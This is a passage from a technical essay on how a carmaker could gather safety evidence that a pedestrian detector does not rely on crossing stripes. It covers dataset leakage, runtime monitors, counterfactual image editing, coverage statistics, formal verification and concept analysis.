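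A sample that matches operation is hard to obtain. It must have the right proportions of listed conditions, such as streets, weather and light, and must also match in features that are not on the list. Random sampling can achieve this, for example if the carmaker records the drives of randomly chosen cars and labels a random selection of their encounters. In the calculation by Salvi and colleagues, the figure of 2.3 images in ten with a miss comes from a public dataset, so it applies only where traffic resembles that dataset.

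Even a perfect sample describes traffic only during the period when it was collected. Two detectors may have the same miss rate in that sample, but if the town later removes its crossings, only the one that relies on stripes will get worse. The amount of data needed is also an obstacle, since supporting a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million independent encounters without a failure.

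### Training and test data from the same places

Public driving datasets often use the same streets for training and test drives, so their tests differ from road operation. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, studied models that predict a map of the surrounding road from sensor data. In nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, 79% of validation samples and 86% of test samples were within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, from six American cities, the figures were 45% and 42%.

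When Lilja and colleagues trained and tested the models in separate areas, the accuracy score of one leading model fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. Training on four times as many frames from the same drives had raised its score by up to 24.9 points with the original nuScenes split, but the gain was at most 0.7 points with separate areas. The models had apparently learned to recognise places. A building or a traffic sign can identify a street from the training data, which lets a model predict the course of a road that no camera can see, but this cue does not help in a new neighbourhood.

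Poh and colleagues looked for the same effect in end-to-end models, which plan the car's path directly from sensor data. In NAVSIMv1, a common benchmark for such models, 89.6% of test scenes are within four metres of a training scene. The team trained each model once on the original split and once on a geographically separate one, and tested both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen in training. On a scale of 0 to 100, the three models that used sensors scored between 3.4 and 6.1 points lower after training on the separate split, while a model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower.

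For the model with the largest loss, the difference was 6.9 points in places where a training drive from the original split had passed, and only 0.7 points where none had. Recognition of places is therefore a much better explanation than a general difference in quality between the two training sets.

The evidence is mixed. Poh and colleagues report that Löwens, Funke and Condurache removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop for one model on a benchmark that partly uses computer-rendered views. Poh and colleagues also left out Pittsburgh, but tested two other models on recorded scenes from the city, and both lost about 11 points. Poh and colleagues leave open whether memorised places also matter in rendered scenes.

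The evidence for object detectors is weaker. Lilja and colleagues consider the original splits fair for object detection, because a vehicle seen in one place during a training drive will usually be gone by the test. Poh and colleagues report that one model's detection score on nuScenes fell from 0.418 to 0.328 when training and validation used separate areas, but the validation scenes also changed and may have been harder. A detector could still memorise fixed objects. For example, it might learn to ignore the bollard outside a particular bakery, pass a test on that street and then brake for a similar bollard elsewhere.

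Whether shared locations make a test misleading depends on where the car will drive. If the emergency braking function operates in only one town and the carmaker has filmed every street, testing on those streets may represent real driving there quite well. The same test would overstate performance in the next town or in a new housing estate.

Newer datasets at least document how close their test locations are to their training locations. In *BhopalMLS* (2026), a dataset of laser scans, 35% of the test route is within five metres of a training route. In *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026) keep test scenes at least 50 metres from all others. Abbaspour and colleagues describe another check, which compares compact fingerprints of the images to find near-duplicates in training and test sets. This check might miss the same street filmed from the opposite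 direction.

### What road operation adds

On the road, the detector encounters pedestrians in their real surroundings, so the carmaker no longer has to guess the mix of streets it will meet. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel" in which a system flags wrong predictions and labelling errors from operation, people or labelling models correct them, and developers retrain and redeploy the model. This method can reveal weaknesses nobody predicted. But retraining also replaces the model the carmaker has been gathering evidence about, so each update needs an argument for how much of the old evidence still applies.

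Missed pedestrians are hard to flag because the detector outputs no box for them. The carmaker has to look for indirect signs, such as a driver braking hard when the detector has detected nobody, or a pedestrian who first appears in the output at 15 metres. In the second case, engineers can label the earlier frames of the recording. If the detector misses someone throughout and the driver does not react, there may be no sign. Flagged cases therefore give only a lower limit on the number of misses, and the carmaker has to label randomly selected recordings to estimate the rate.

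Labelling is expensive, so researchers have developed methods that estimate a model's performance on new data without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods fail on datasets whose groups carry a strong spurious correlation, but work reasonably well when the groups are formed without one. A detector that treats missing stripes as evidence against a pedestrian may report an empty road with high confidence, so its scores would give little warning.

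Field data also let the carmaker check the assumptions of its safety case. Suppose the case assumes that 40% of pedestrians are away from crossings. If roadworks or a new school raise the share to 60%, the miss rate of the detector in the example rises from 8.6% to 12.4%. The carmaker should decide in advance which changes will trigger a review and who can restrict the function in the meantime. Reviews at fixed intervals are also useful, because a change may be too small to trigger a review on its own. In both kinds of review, reviewers will overlook any cue that nobody has named unless they take a fresh look at the failures.

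### Whether a monitor notices missing stripes

A runtime monitor checks the detector while the car is driving and can warn the driver or restrict the function. Many monitors, like SMIRK's, look for unfamiliar inputs, so they are unlikely to react to an ordinary unmarked street at dusk.

Older experiments suggest that the cue can even make a monitor less effective. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) reports that image classifiers became much worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the spurious correlation in their training data grew. Inputs that contained the familiar background but none of the known objects remained especially difficult. The closest equivalent in the town is a bollard at a crossing, rather than a pedestrian on an unmarked street. Such a bollard could cause ghost braking.

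Salvi and colleagues designed a monitor that predicts from the driving conditions whether a detector is likely to miss an object, rather than checking whether an image is unfamiliar. They ran an existing YOLO detector on images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset, and recorded whether it missed an object in each. They then trained the monitor on 6,127 images to learn which conditions were associated with misses.

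It has eight inputs: weather, type of scene, time of day, brightness, contrast, clarity, and two yes-or-no judgements, one for whether the image is blurry and one for whether it is low in contrast. The learning procedure groups similar conditions around a typical example and gives each group a rule, such as "if conditions resemble this clear night on a city street, expect a miss". The rules are "fuzzy" because an image can partly belong to a group. Two of the ten resulting groups predicted unreliable detection. Salvi and colleagues excluded those two from the ODD and tested the monitor on the remaining 87% of 2,626 further images.

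| Result, as a share of test images | Any missed object | Hazardous miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the monitor caught | 1.75% | 0% |
| Misses it did not catch | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| False alarms | 1.4% | 3.2% |

The monitor raised an alarm for about 3% of the images and caught about 4% of the images with a missed object. About 55% of its alarms were correct, compared with the 41% expected from random alarms. It caught none of the roughly 11 hazardous misses, but these were too few for a precise estimate.

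Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that their monitor increased safety more than other monitors did, but it had the lowest safety gain of the five in both comparisons. Its advantage was that it rarely interrupted the detector without cause. Another monitor, a neural network, caught most of the hazardous misses but raised false alarms for 77% of the images. Salvi and colleagues attribute their monitor's low gain to conditions where the detector is already reliable, which leave little room for improvement. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the detector missing an object in about 41% of the images, although most of these misses were not hazardous.

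For the town detector, the choice of inputs matters more than these scores. The monitor cannot distinguish between two city streets in the same light and weather, even if only one has a crossing. The carmaker could add the presence of markings as a ninth input, and the monitor might then learn that the detector is unreliable on unmarked streets at dusk. But the carmaker can add only cues it has already identified. Restricting the braking function on every unmarked street at dusk would also remove the protection where pedestrians need it.

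## Evidence from counterfactual tests

A held-out test may show that the town detector misses more people on unmarked streets, but those streets also have more parked cars, different kerbs and fewer street lamps than the town centre. To find out whether the missing stripes cause the extra misses, the carmaker needs pairs of scenes that differ only in the stripes. In a counterfactual test, the carmaker runs the detector on both versions of many such pairs and counts how often the result changes.

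Gansch and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguish counterfactual questions from questions about correlations and interventions. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in one particular case if one thing had been different. They are usually the hardest to answer, because nobody can replay the case. But a carmaker can replay a recorded scene through a perception model as often as it likes. The difficulty is producing a version of the scene without the stripes.

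### The procedure

1. Name the cue and the change, for instance removing all crossing markings near the pedestrian.
2. Choose scenes that played no part in training, including difficult ones.
3. Make a second version of each scene in which only the cue has changed.
4. Run the same detector, with the same threshold, on both versions.
5. Count the pairs in which the detector loses or gains a detection.
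6. Compare the result with a limit set before the test.

Suppose the carmaker does this with 1,000 scenes, each showing one pedestrian at a crossing. The detector finds 930 pedestrians both with and without the stripes, 12 only with them and 8 only without them, and misses 50 in both versions. Those 50 provide no evidence of lost detections. If the limit concerns pedestrians whom the detector finds when the stripes are present, the relevant rate is 12 of 942, or 1.3%.

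The limit should come from the safety analysis. For the road-sign detector, Hawkins derives the acceptable probability of missing a stop sign from the number the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles and the number it will pass in that distance. The carmaker could do the same. If its safety case allows 40 additional misses per 100,000 encounters, and 40,000 of those encounters are away from crossings, the limit is 40/40,000, or 1 in 1,000. The carmaker should also fix the scenes and the threshold in advance, so that nobody can drop an unfavourable scene after seeing the result.

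### Four ways to make the pairs

| Method | Control | Realism | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Engineers can rerun a scene with one setting changed | Limited by the quality of the simulator | The detector may react differently to rendered stripes than to real ones |
| Cutting and pasting | The object's pixels stay the same | Real object and real background, but perhaps in different light | Visible edges, missing shadows, wrong scale |
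| Generative editing | Depends on how well the editor follows an instruction | Often high at first sight | Remnants of the cue and changes that nobody asked for |
| Staged photography | Good for the cue, weaker for everything else | Highest | Light, posture and traffic change between photographs |

Simulation gives the cleanest comparison. For example, the SMIRK team could have run each of its 4,928 pedestrian scenarios with and without crossing markings, and the simulator would also have adjusted the light reflected from the road. But a detector that does not rely on crossing markings in simulation might still rely on them on real roads.

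Staged photography needs no image editing, but it is slow. The carmaker could close a street, put a dummy in the road, photograph it from a fixed camera, then lay removable stripes and photograph it again. A passing cloud can spoil a pair by changing the light. A few dozen staged pairs would still be a useful check on a larger set of edited ones, because if the model's results on the two sets differed greatly, that would cast doubt on the editing.

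Generative editing, in which an image generator changes a photograph according to an instruction, has become the most common choice in recent work on driving. *SparseWAM* (2026), a paper on models that plan a car's driving, uses this method to produce 400 pairs of images for each of four edits: removing the vehicle ahead, adding a pedestrian, turning day into night and adding rain. The paper warns that such editing "can fail silently", for example by leaving part of the target visible or altering the road layout. Two annotators therefore checked every edited image to confirm that the edit was complete, that the road, other road users and viewpoint had not changed, and that the result looked real.

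The pipeline in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) automates more of the work. A detector lists the objects in the scene, a vision-language model proposes at most one edit from a list of ten, and an image generator carries it out. The list covers only traffic lights, pedestrians and stop signs, so the carmaker would have to add edits to crossing markings before it could use such a pipeline.

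An editor can also have learned spurious correlations. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) explains that a text instruction does not specify which things cause which, so the generator falls back on correlations in its training data, and even a minor edit can bring unintended changes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of fast methods that change a person's gender along with their hair colour. An editor instructed to remove a crossing might also remove the traffic light beside it or turn a waiting pedestrian into a strolling one. The carmaker would then attribute a change to the stripes when it came from the pedestrian's posture.

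Replacing a whole background creates even more opportunities for editing errors. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026) reports that filling in new backgrounds around real objects produced blurred transitions and extra objects, which the generator apparently added because of what was in the foreground. An extra person in the background would be a particular problem when testing a pedestrian detector.

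Counterfactual tests of cars that combine several sensors need matching edits in each sensor's data. If the carmaker erased a parked van from the camera image but left it in the laser scan, the test would measure how the system handles conflicting sensor data. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) presents a method that inserts an object into camera and laser data together, guided by a three-dimensional box. Painted stripes have almost no height, so a laser scan would register them mainly through their brightness.

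### Two experiments with changed backgrounds

Zlotnikov and colleagues cite earlier evidence that backgrounds affect detectors. In work from 2018, mismatched objects and backgrounds made detection worse, and in work from 2020, changing the background alone suppressed detections. Their ContextShift experiment is much larger, with 131,885 altered samples based on 4,952 photographs. Natural backgrounds led to 90% to 227% more missed objects. That test used 1,079 photographs with a single object each, from 30 classes such as vehicles, animals and furniture. They excluded replacement backgrounds in which a separate detector found any object, so that every correct detection had to be of the pasted object.

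They also put objects in front of artificial backgrounds. Misses rose by an average of 13% with a plain colour, 20% with a smooth gradient and 32% with coarse noise. These figures come from the full set of photographs, so they are not directly comparable with those for natural backgrounds. The differences between the three still show that the result depends on what replaces the background as well as on its removal. The carmaker should therefore try more than one substitute for the stripes, such as fresh asphalt, patched asphalt and cobbles.

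*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a YOLO detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs from Alaska. Like pedestrian detection, the task is to find one kind of living object in a limited range of surroundings. The team cut out the seals from the 44 test images in which the detector had reported a seal and placed them in 15 generated environments, including beaches, offices and cities, to make 660 composites.

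The detector lost its detections in only 42 photographs, or 6.4%, but three of the 15 environments accounted for 29 of those losses, with 14 on beaches, 8 on rocks and 7 in winter scenes. The loss rate on beaches was 31.8%, although with only 44 beach photographs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 48%. The detector also reported seals that did not exist among clouds and in studio backgrounds, and the count of lost detections does not include these errors.

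The two experiments differ on how much backgrounds matter partly because they measure the effect differently. Zlotnikov and colleagues report relative increases. If a detector originally missed 10% of objects, an increase of 150% would mean that it missed 25%. The seal study's 6.4% is an absolute rate, and it covers only the easier cases, because the study began with images in which the detector had already found a seal. The experiments make it plausible that a detector could miss a pedestrian when the surroundings change, and that an average over many surroundings would hide the worst one. But neither experiment changed one specific cue, such as crossing markings, in a road scene, so the carmaker has to measure that effect itself.

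### How much a set of tests covers

The carmaker can measure the coverage of its counterfactual tests on three levels. Suppose it has named 20 cues, each with a reference state and three other values. For markings, the reference state might be bare asphalt, and the other values fresh stripes, worn stripes and stripes half covered by snow. Gansch and colleagues define the average causal effect of such a factor by comparing each value with the reference:

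average causal effect = P(Y | do(X = x)) − P(Y | do(X = reference))

Here Y could be a missed pedestrian, and "do" means that someone set the factor to this value instead of just observing it. Twenty cues with three values each give 60 comparisons. If the ODD has three levels of light, three kinds of weather and two levels of occlusion, there are 18 sets of conditions in which to make each comparison.

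Now suppose the carmaker tests one value of every cue in three of the 18 conditions.

| Level | What there is to test | Tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named cues | 20 cues | 20 | 100% |
| Cue values | 60 changes from a reference state | 20 | 33% |
| Combinations across ODD conditions | 31,860 cases with one or two changed cues | 60 | 0.2% |

The last row counts the 60 single changes and the 1,710 possible pairs of changes to different cues, each under 18 conditions. All three percentages describe the same tests, so reporting only the 100% in a safety case would be misleading. A carmaker could also raise its coverage by deleting untested cues from its list, so the list should be complete before testing starts, and the safety case should explain any later deletion.

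Coverage does not measure how many scenes were used to test each case. By the 3/n rule, if none of 300 independent pairs shows a changed detection, the carmaker can be 95% confident that the change rate for that cue is below about 1%. That is ten times the limit of 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below the limit would take about 3,000 independent pairs with no changed detections. The 15 versions of one seal photograph would not count as 15 independent pairs.

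With 20 cues, the carmaker would be making 20 such statements, each with up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one could be as high as 64%. To be 95% confident in all 20 bounds together, it can allow each a 0.25% chance of error:

joint bound for each cue = ln(20/0.05) / 300 = 5.99 / 300 ≈ 2%

Restoring the 1% bound would take about 600 pairs per cue, or 12,000 in total. Meeting the limit of 1 in 1,000 for every cue would take about 120,000 pairs.

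Even then, the carmaker would have changed only one cue at a time, leaving interactions within the 190 possible pairs of its 20 cues untested. Suppose the detector finds a faint figure only when stripes or a dropped kerb are nearby. Removing either cue alone changes nothing because the other remains, so both tests pass. But on a residential street with neither, the detector misses the person. If each cue is either present or absent, testing every pair would take 211 versions of each scene (one with every cue present, 20 with one removed and 190 with two removed), or 63,300 images for 300 scenes. The carmaker could reduce the number by starting with cues that usually occur together in the town, since those are the most likely to substitute for each other.

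### Changes caused or hidden by the edit

A changed detection supports the claim that the detector relies on stripes only if nothing else in the image changed. The seal study shows how easily an edit can break this condition. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also used an image generator to try to replace the seals in the 44 photographs with boats, but in 24 cases it removed the seal without adding a boat. They report that the detector's output flipped in 26 of the 44 cases. Only 10 of these flips came from images with a convincing boat, and the other 16 came from failed edits. Some replacements that looked almost alike gave opposite results, with no detection in one and a seal reported with a score of 0.45 in the other.

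A control edit helps separate the effect of the cue from the effect of editing. The carmaker could have the editor repaint a patch of plain asphalt as large as the crossing and as close to the pedestrian, leaving the stripes intact. If removing the stripes makes the model miss 12 of 1,000 pedestrians and repainting asphalt makes it miss 9, most of the 12 misses may have nothing to do with the stripes, and chance could easily explain the difference of three. The carmaker could also add stripes to unmarked streets. If removing stripes lowers detection and adding them raises it, editing is a less likely explanation, since erasing and painting are unlikely to leave the same traces.

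*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes another kind of control. The researchers inserted generated objects into street photographs. To test whether detectors responded to the objects or to the sharp edges around them, they also inserted plain white and grey ovals, and patterned frames with no content. A detector that reports an object in an empty frame is responding to the edge.

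The range of backgrounds in the ContextShift experiment can serve as a control for traces of pasting. Zlotnikov and colleagues used the same procedure to paste objects onto well-matched and badly matched backgrounds. For the least usual pairings, the share of objects for which a detector proposed at least one suitable box fell by 22.5%, compared with 3.6% for pairings in the middle of the range. Traces of pasting alone should have affected both groups about equally. The trends also held when the team changed how it blended the object into the background. An unusual background may still differ more from the object in lighting or scale, so the comparison does not completely rule out side effects of pasting.

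Moving an object within its own photograph is a rougher check, because it also involves cutting, pasting and filling a hole. The detectors kept 94% of their original accuracy score on average after such a move, but only 78% to 93%, depending on the detector, after a change of background. The two tests used different photographs, and moving an object also changes its context.

Editing artefacts can hide reliance on a cue as well as imitate it. If the editor leaves a faint ghost of the stripes, the detector may keep using them, and its score will not change between the two images. The editor can also leave traces that raise the score. If the training data included synthetic pedestrians from a similar generator, the detector may associate those traces with people, so erasing the stripes would remove one cue and add another.

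Since human inspectors would miss such faint traces, the carmaker could train a separate classifier to tell edited from unedited images. If the classifier succeeds, the edits have left traces, though these may not affect the detector. The carmaker could also check the detector's scores for objects far from the edit, such as a parked car across the street. If those scores change as much as the pedestrian's, the editor has probably altered more than the crossing.

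Even if the editor works perfectly, the choice of edit can also undermine the inference. *FACTOR* (2026) describes a method for detectors that find objects named in free text. The method changes an image's brightness, contrast, blur, noise, texture and weather in sequence to produce one altered image, and attributes any difference in the detector's output to features that should not matter. But blur and noise also remove detail from the object itself, so a detector that ignored the surroundings would react too. Combining six changes in one image also makes it impossible to tell which of them caused the difference.

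### Scenes in which the figure is faint

As the ideal scores for the town showed, the stripes matter most when the figure is faint, so a test made up mostly of clear scenes can miss strong reliance. Suppose removing the stripes makes the detector miss half of the partly hidden people at dusk but changes no other detections. If 1 scene in 100 shows such a person, a test on 300 randomly chosen scenes has about a 22% chance of showing no change. The resulting upper bound of 1% on the share of scenes affected would be correct, but it would not reveal how strongly the detector relies on the stripes at dusk.

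Separate limits for difficult conditions therefore need their own sets of pairs. The carmaker will need more scenes for these conditions than for daylight, because the detector misses some people both with and without the stripes, and those pairs can't show a lost detection. If it finds only 180 of 300 half-hidden people with the stripes present and still finds all 180 without them, the upper bound on the rate of lost detections is 3/180, or 1.7%.

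Checking the edited images can make the test set too easy. If annotators reject more edited images at dusk because flaws are common there, the remaining pairs will be easier than the original selection. Choosing only scenes in which the detector succeeds has a similar effect. The seal study left out 32 of its 76 test images because they contained no detection above the threshold, so it could not reveal seals that the detector would find only against a new background. The carmaker should report how many scenes it rejected in each condition and replace them with equally difficult ones.

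A counterfactual test could also vary the difficulty of detection. Engineers could start with a clearly visible person and cover more and more of the figure until the detector misses it, once with pedestrian-crossing stripes in the scene and once without. If the detector tolerates 60% occlusion with the stripes but only 40% without them, the stripes are compensating for missing evidence of the person. This is more informative than a count of changed detections because it shows the conditions under which the cue begins to matter.

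### Searching for cues that nobody has named

The procedure starts with a cue that someone has already named. Some methods reverse the order by first generating changes to an image that alter the model's output. People then look for a pattern in those changes.

*Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) uses a generator to edit photographs so that a model's estimate of a person's age changes. To make a young person appear old to the model, the generator often added glasses. The researchers then tested this cue directly. They masked the area around the eyes in other photographs, had an image editor add glasses, and compared the model's estimates before and after, which confirmed that the model relied on glasses. A carmaker could likewise ask a generator for the smallest change that makes its detector miss a pedestrian. If the generator often dimmed street lamps, engineers could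 then test whether the detector relies on them.

Glasses are easy to recognise and describe, and a face fills most of the photograph, whereas a street scene contains far more that could change. The generator also has to be able to produce the cue, and if it changes several features together, people may name the wrong one. For example, if it darkened the whole pavement whenever it dimmed a lamp, engineers might blame the pavement. The second, controlled edit guards against that mistake, but it cannot reveal a cue that the search never produces.

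Finding one spurious cue does not show how often such a search succeeds, because nobody knows which cues it missed. To estimate the success rate, the carmaker has to plant cues itself. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that researchers build datasets with intentional spurious correlations to test how well methods cope with them. The carmaker could train 20 trial detectors, each with a different planted cue, confirm that each relies on its cue, and give them to engineers who have not been told what the cues are. If the engineers found 17 of the 20, the success rate would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%. This figure would apply only to cues like the planted ones, and real cues may be weaker, work only in combination, or have no simple name. Concept analysis, which looks inside the model, can also suggest what to edit.

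### Formal verification as an exhaustive test

A counterfactual test compares a scene with a few altered versions, whereas formal verification covers every version that a mathematical description allows. A program called a verifier takes the network, an image and this description, and either proves that no permitted change produces a wrong answer or finds one that does.

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, applied both ordinary testing and verification to natural changes such as haze. They describe uniform haze with one formula for every pixel:

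x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

Here x is the original colour, C the colour of the haze and ε its density, from 0 (clear) to 1 (nothing but haze). In ordinary testing, DeepCert repeatedly halves an interval of densities to search for the one at which a classifier first fails. The verifier instead searches all densities from 0 to a chosen maximum for one at which a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one.

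The ordinary test and the verifier gave the same result for 30 images of speed signs, but differed on one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs. The ordinary test put the first error at a density of 0.365, while the verifier found one at 0.0723. The classifier was wrong at 0.0723, 0.1 and 0.15, but right again at 0.18 and 0.2. The ordinary test uses a halving procedure that starts at 0.5, where the classifier was wrong, and then tries 0.25, where it was right. It then searches only between those two values, so it never tries the densities where the earlier error occurs. This small classifier was right on only about half of the normal test images, but any test that samples a continuous change at a few points could miss an error in the same way.

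The experiments with signs also show that an unchanged output does not prove that the object is still visible to the model. Haze barely reduced accuracy on one class of speed sign, because the classifiers assigned even an image of solid haze to that class. A test of the town detector should therefore include a few versions of each scene with no pedestrian.

The carmaker could adapt the haze formula to fading paint by applying it only to the pixels of the stripes and replacing C with the colour of the asphalt. A proof for all ε from 0 to 1 would then cover every stage of uniform fading in that scene. It would not cover patchy wear, yellow paint or snow, because the formula does not describe them. Each proof also concerns only one image, so even proofs for many streets would cover only a sample of scenes.

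An industrial case shows how the description of a change can limit the guarantee. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, verified part of an airborne system that detects wildfires in infrared images. They first checked whether strengthening the signal from a fire could lower the network's confidence. Only one number varied, and the verifiers completed every such check in under five minutes. The team then checked whether the network would still detect a fire for every permitted combination of its position within a pixel, its intensity and the sensor's blur, which was much harder. The manufacturer's formula for the blur also contained operations that verifiers could not handle, so the team trained a second neural network to imitate it. The resulting proof applies to the real sensor only as far as the imitation is accurate.

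A street scene is harder to describe than a point of heat. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends verification to camera movements, but only for mostly flat scenes, such as road markings and traffic signs. It could cover the crossing seen from slightly different angles, but not the three-dimensional person standing on it. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports checks that take less than a second for changes in brightness and motion blur. These changes affect the whole image, whereas a spurious cue usually occupies one part of the scene.

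The size of the network is another obstacle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an object-detection task based on YOLO. The task's designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and reduced the images to 52 by 52 pixels. Each image contains 8,112 numbers, compared with over six million from a high-definition camera. The property to verify is that at least one box still identifies the same object after small changes to the pixels. Another task concerns indoor cameras that move by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A carmaker could now use verification for a small classifier or a reduced version of its detector, but a proof about the reduced version would not apply to the detector in the car.

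## Evidence from concept and attribution analyses

In held-out and counterfactual tests, engineers change the detector's input and record its output. The carmaker can also look inside the detector. In a concept analysis, its engineers search the network for representations of things people can name, such as "leg" or "crossing", and measure how these affect the output. In an attribution analysis, they mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a detection. Either analysis might reveal a cue that nobody had put on the list. The results are much weaker evidence than they seem for another argument the carmaker may want to make, that its detector finds people by their legs and heads and therefore not by the stripes around them.

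### From example photographs to a direction

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a widely used method of concept analysis. For crossing markings, it would work as follows.

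1. Collect a few dozen photographs of crossings and as many random photographs.
2. Run them all through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the crossings. This is the concept activation vector.
5. For each image of a pedestrian, calculate how the pedestrian score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction.

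The result of the last step is the sensitivity of the score to the concept:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here v is the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1, and f(x) stands for the layer's activations for image x. The function h is the raw pedestrian score that the remaining layers compute from those activations, before the network converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of pedestrian images in which the sensitivity is positive:

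TCAV score = (number of pedestrian images with S(x) > 0) / (number of pedestrian images)

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the vector for "crossing marking" is v = (0.6, 0.8).

| Pedestrian image | Gradient | Sensitivity to "crossing marking" |
|---|---|---|
| Half hidden at dusk, at a crossing | (2.0, 1.0) | 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 2.0 |
| Full daylight, at a crossing | (0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 |
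| Full daylight, unmarked street | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.04 |
| Pale trousers against white paint | (−1.0, −0.5) | −1.0 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The half-hidden person counts as much toward this score as the person in daylight at the crossing, although the effect is 20 times larger for the half-hidden person. Kim and colleagues note that another measure could take the size into account. A safety case should report the sizes separately for easy and difficult scenes. The sensitivities are also local, so they describe the effect of small changes. A sensitivity of 2.0 means that a step of 0.1 along the direction would raise the raw score by about 0.2, enough to lift a confidence from 0.50 to 0.55. Erasing a whole crossing is a much larger step, and the network may respond to it quite differently.

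Any set of photographs, even a random one, yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This guards against chance results, but it is poorly suited to a safety case. If stripes strongly raised the score of half the pedestrians and strongly lowered that of the other half, the TCAV score would be 0.5 and researchers would discard the concept. A score near 0 is not reassuring either, because the concept then lowers the score of almost every pedestrian.

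### Why legs and heads do not exclude stripes

A report that the detector "has learned the concept of a leg" could mean that engineers can decode legs from its activations, or that legs influence its output. A reader might also take it to mean that only the body influences its output.

Being able to decode a concept from a network's activations proves little on its own. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues point out in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) that the original image already contains the information, since people can see the leg in it. A classifier could therefore also decode the concept from a network that merely copied its input. Researchers usually restrict themselves to linear classifiers for this reason, but with few examples even these succeed too easily. A layer with 256 values at each point of a 20-by-20 grid has 102,400 activations.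 With that many dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any 60 photographs into two groups of 30, such as those taken on Mondays and those taken on Tuesdays, so only its accuracy on new photographs counts as evidence.

A layer may also contain information that later layers ignore, which is why TCAV measures influence. But a positive result for legs leaves open what else has influence. Consider an invented detector that adds up the strengths of three concepts, each between 0 and 1:

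raw score = 4 × legs + 3 × head + 2.5 × stripes − 4

| Person | Legs | Head | Confidence with stripes | Confidence without stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full daylight | 1 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.95 |
| At dusk, legs hidden by a parked car | 0 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

Legs and head raise the detector's score in every image, so both get the maximum TCAV score of 1, yet the detector still misses the second person on an unmarked street. Testing only body parts would therefore have given the carmaker the result it hoped for. Also testing "stripes" would expose the problem, but the detector might still rely on dropped kerbs, street lamps or other untested cues.

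The influence of legs may partly be an influence of stripes. Kim and colleagues observe that the vectors of related concepts are often far from perpendicular. If the vectors for "leg" and "crossing" were 60 degrees apart, each step towards "leg" would also be half a step towards "crossing", since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Some such overlap seems likely in data where 92 of every 100 pedestrians are at a crossing.

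### Body parts in pedestrian detectors

Engineers can study the role of body parts without inspecting the network's internals, by comparing how well it detects pedestrians with different parts hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) did this for several existing pedestrian detectors using the equal opportunity difference, which measures the gap in detection between two groups. At one threshold in the study, the average difference was 21.1% for hidden joints in the lower body, 12.2% for the upper body and 4.7% for the head. The detectors also missed people with their legs together significantly more often than people in mid-stride.

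These figures suggest that the detectors depend more on legs and hips than on heads. The figures are correlations, though, and people with hidden legs are often behind a vehicle, so their surroundings differ too. For the town, the finding is relevant to people who step out between parked cars, which hide their legs.

In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) attached small linear models to a layer of two existing object detectors, leaving the detectors unchanged. Each linear model marks where a certain body part appears in the image. They then checked whether the detectors' outputs were consistent with the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person, so that a body part at some point in the image implies a person close by.

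Because a network's outputs are matters of degree, they used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In one of the versions they compared, a body part of strength a and a person of strength b give the rule a truth value of

min(1, 1 − a + b)

Suppose the inner layer registers a head with strength 0.9 on an unmarked street at dusk, but the detector's output for a person is 0.2. The rule has a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.5 subtracts this value from 1, gets 0.7, and raises an alarm.

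Schwalbe and colleagues propose three uses for such rules in verification: picking out test images that break them, comparing networks by their average consistency, and monitoring a detector in operation. They report that a single rule could uncover "a substantial proportion of detection errors". For the town, such a monitor has an advantage over one that looks for unfamiliar images, because it reacts to contradictions within the network, which can occur on an ordinary street. The carmaker could add the reverse rule, that every person must have a visible body part, to catch cases where the detector mistakes a bollard at a crossing for a pedestrian.

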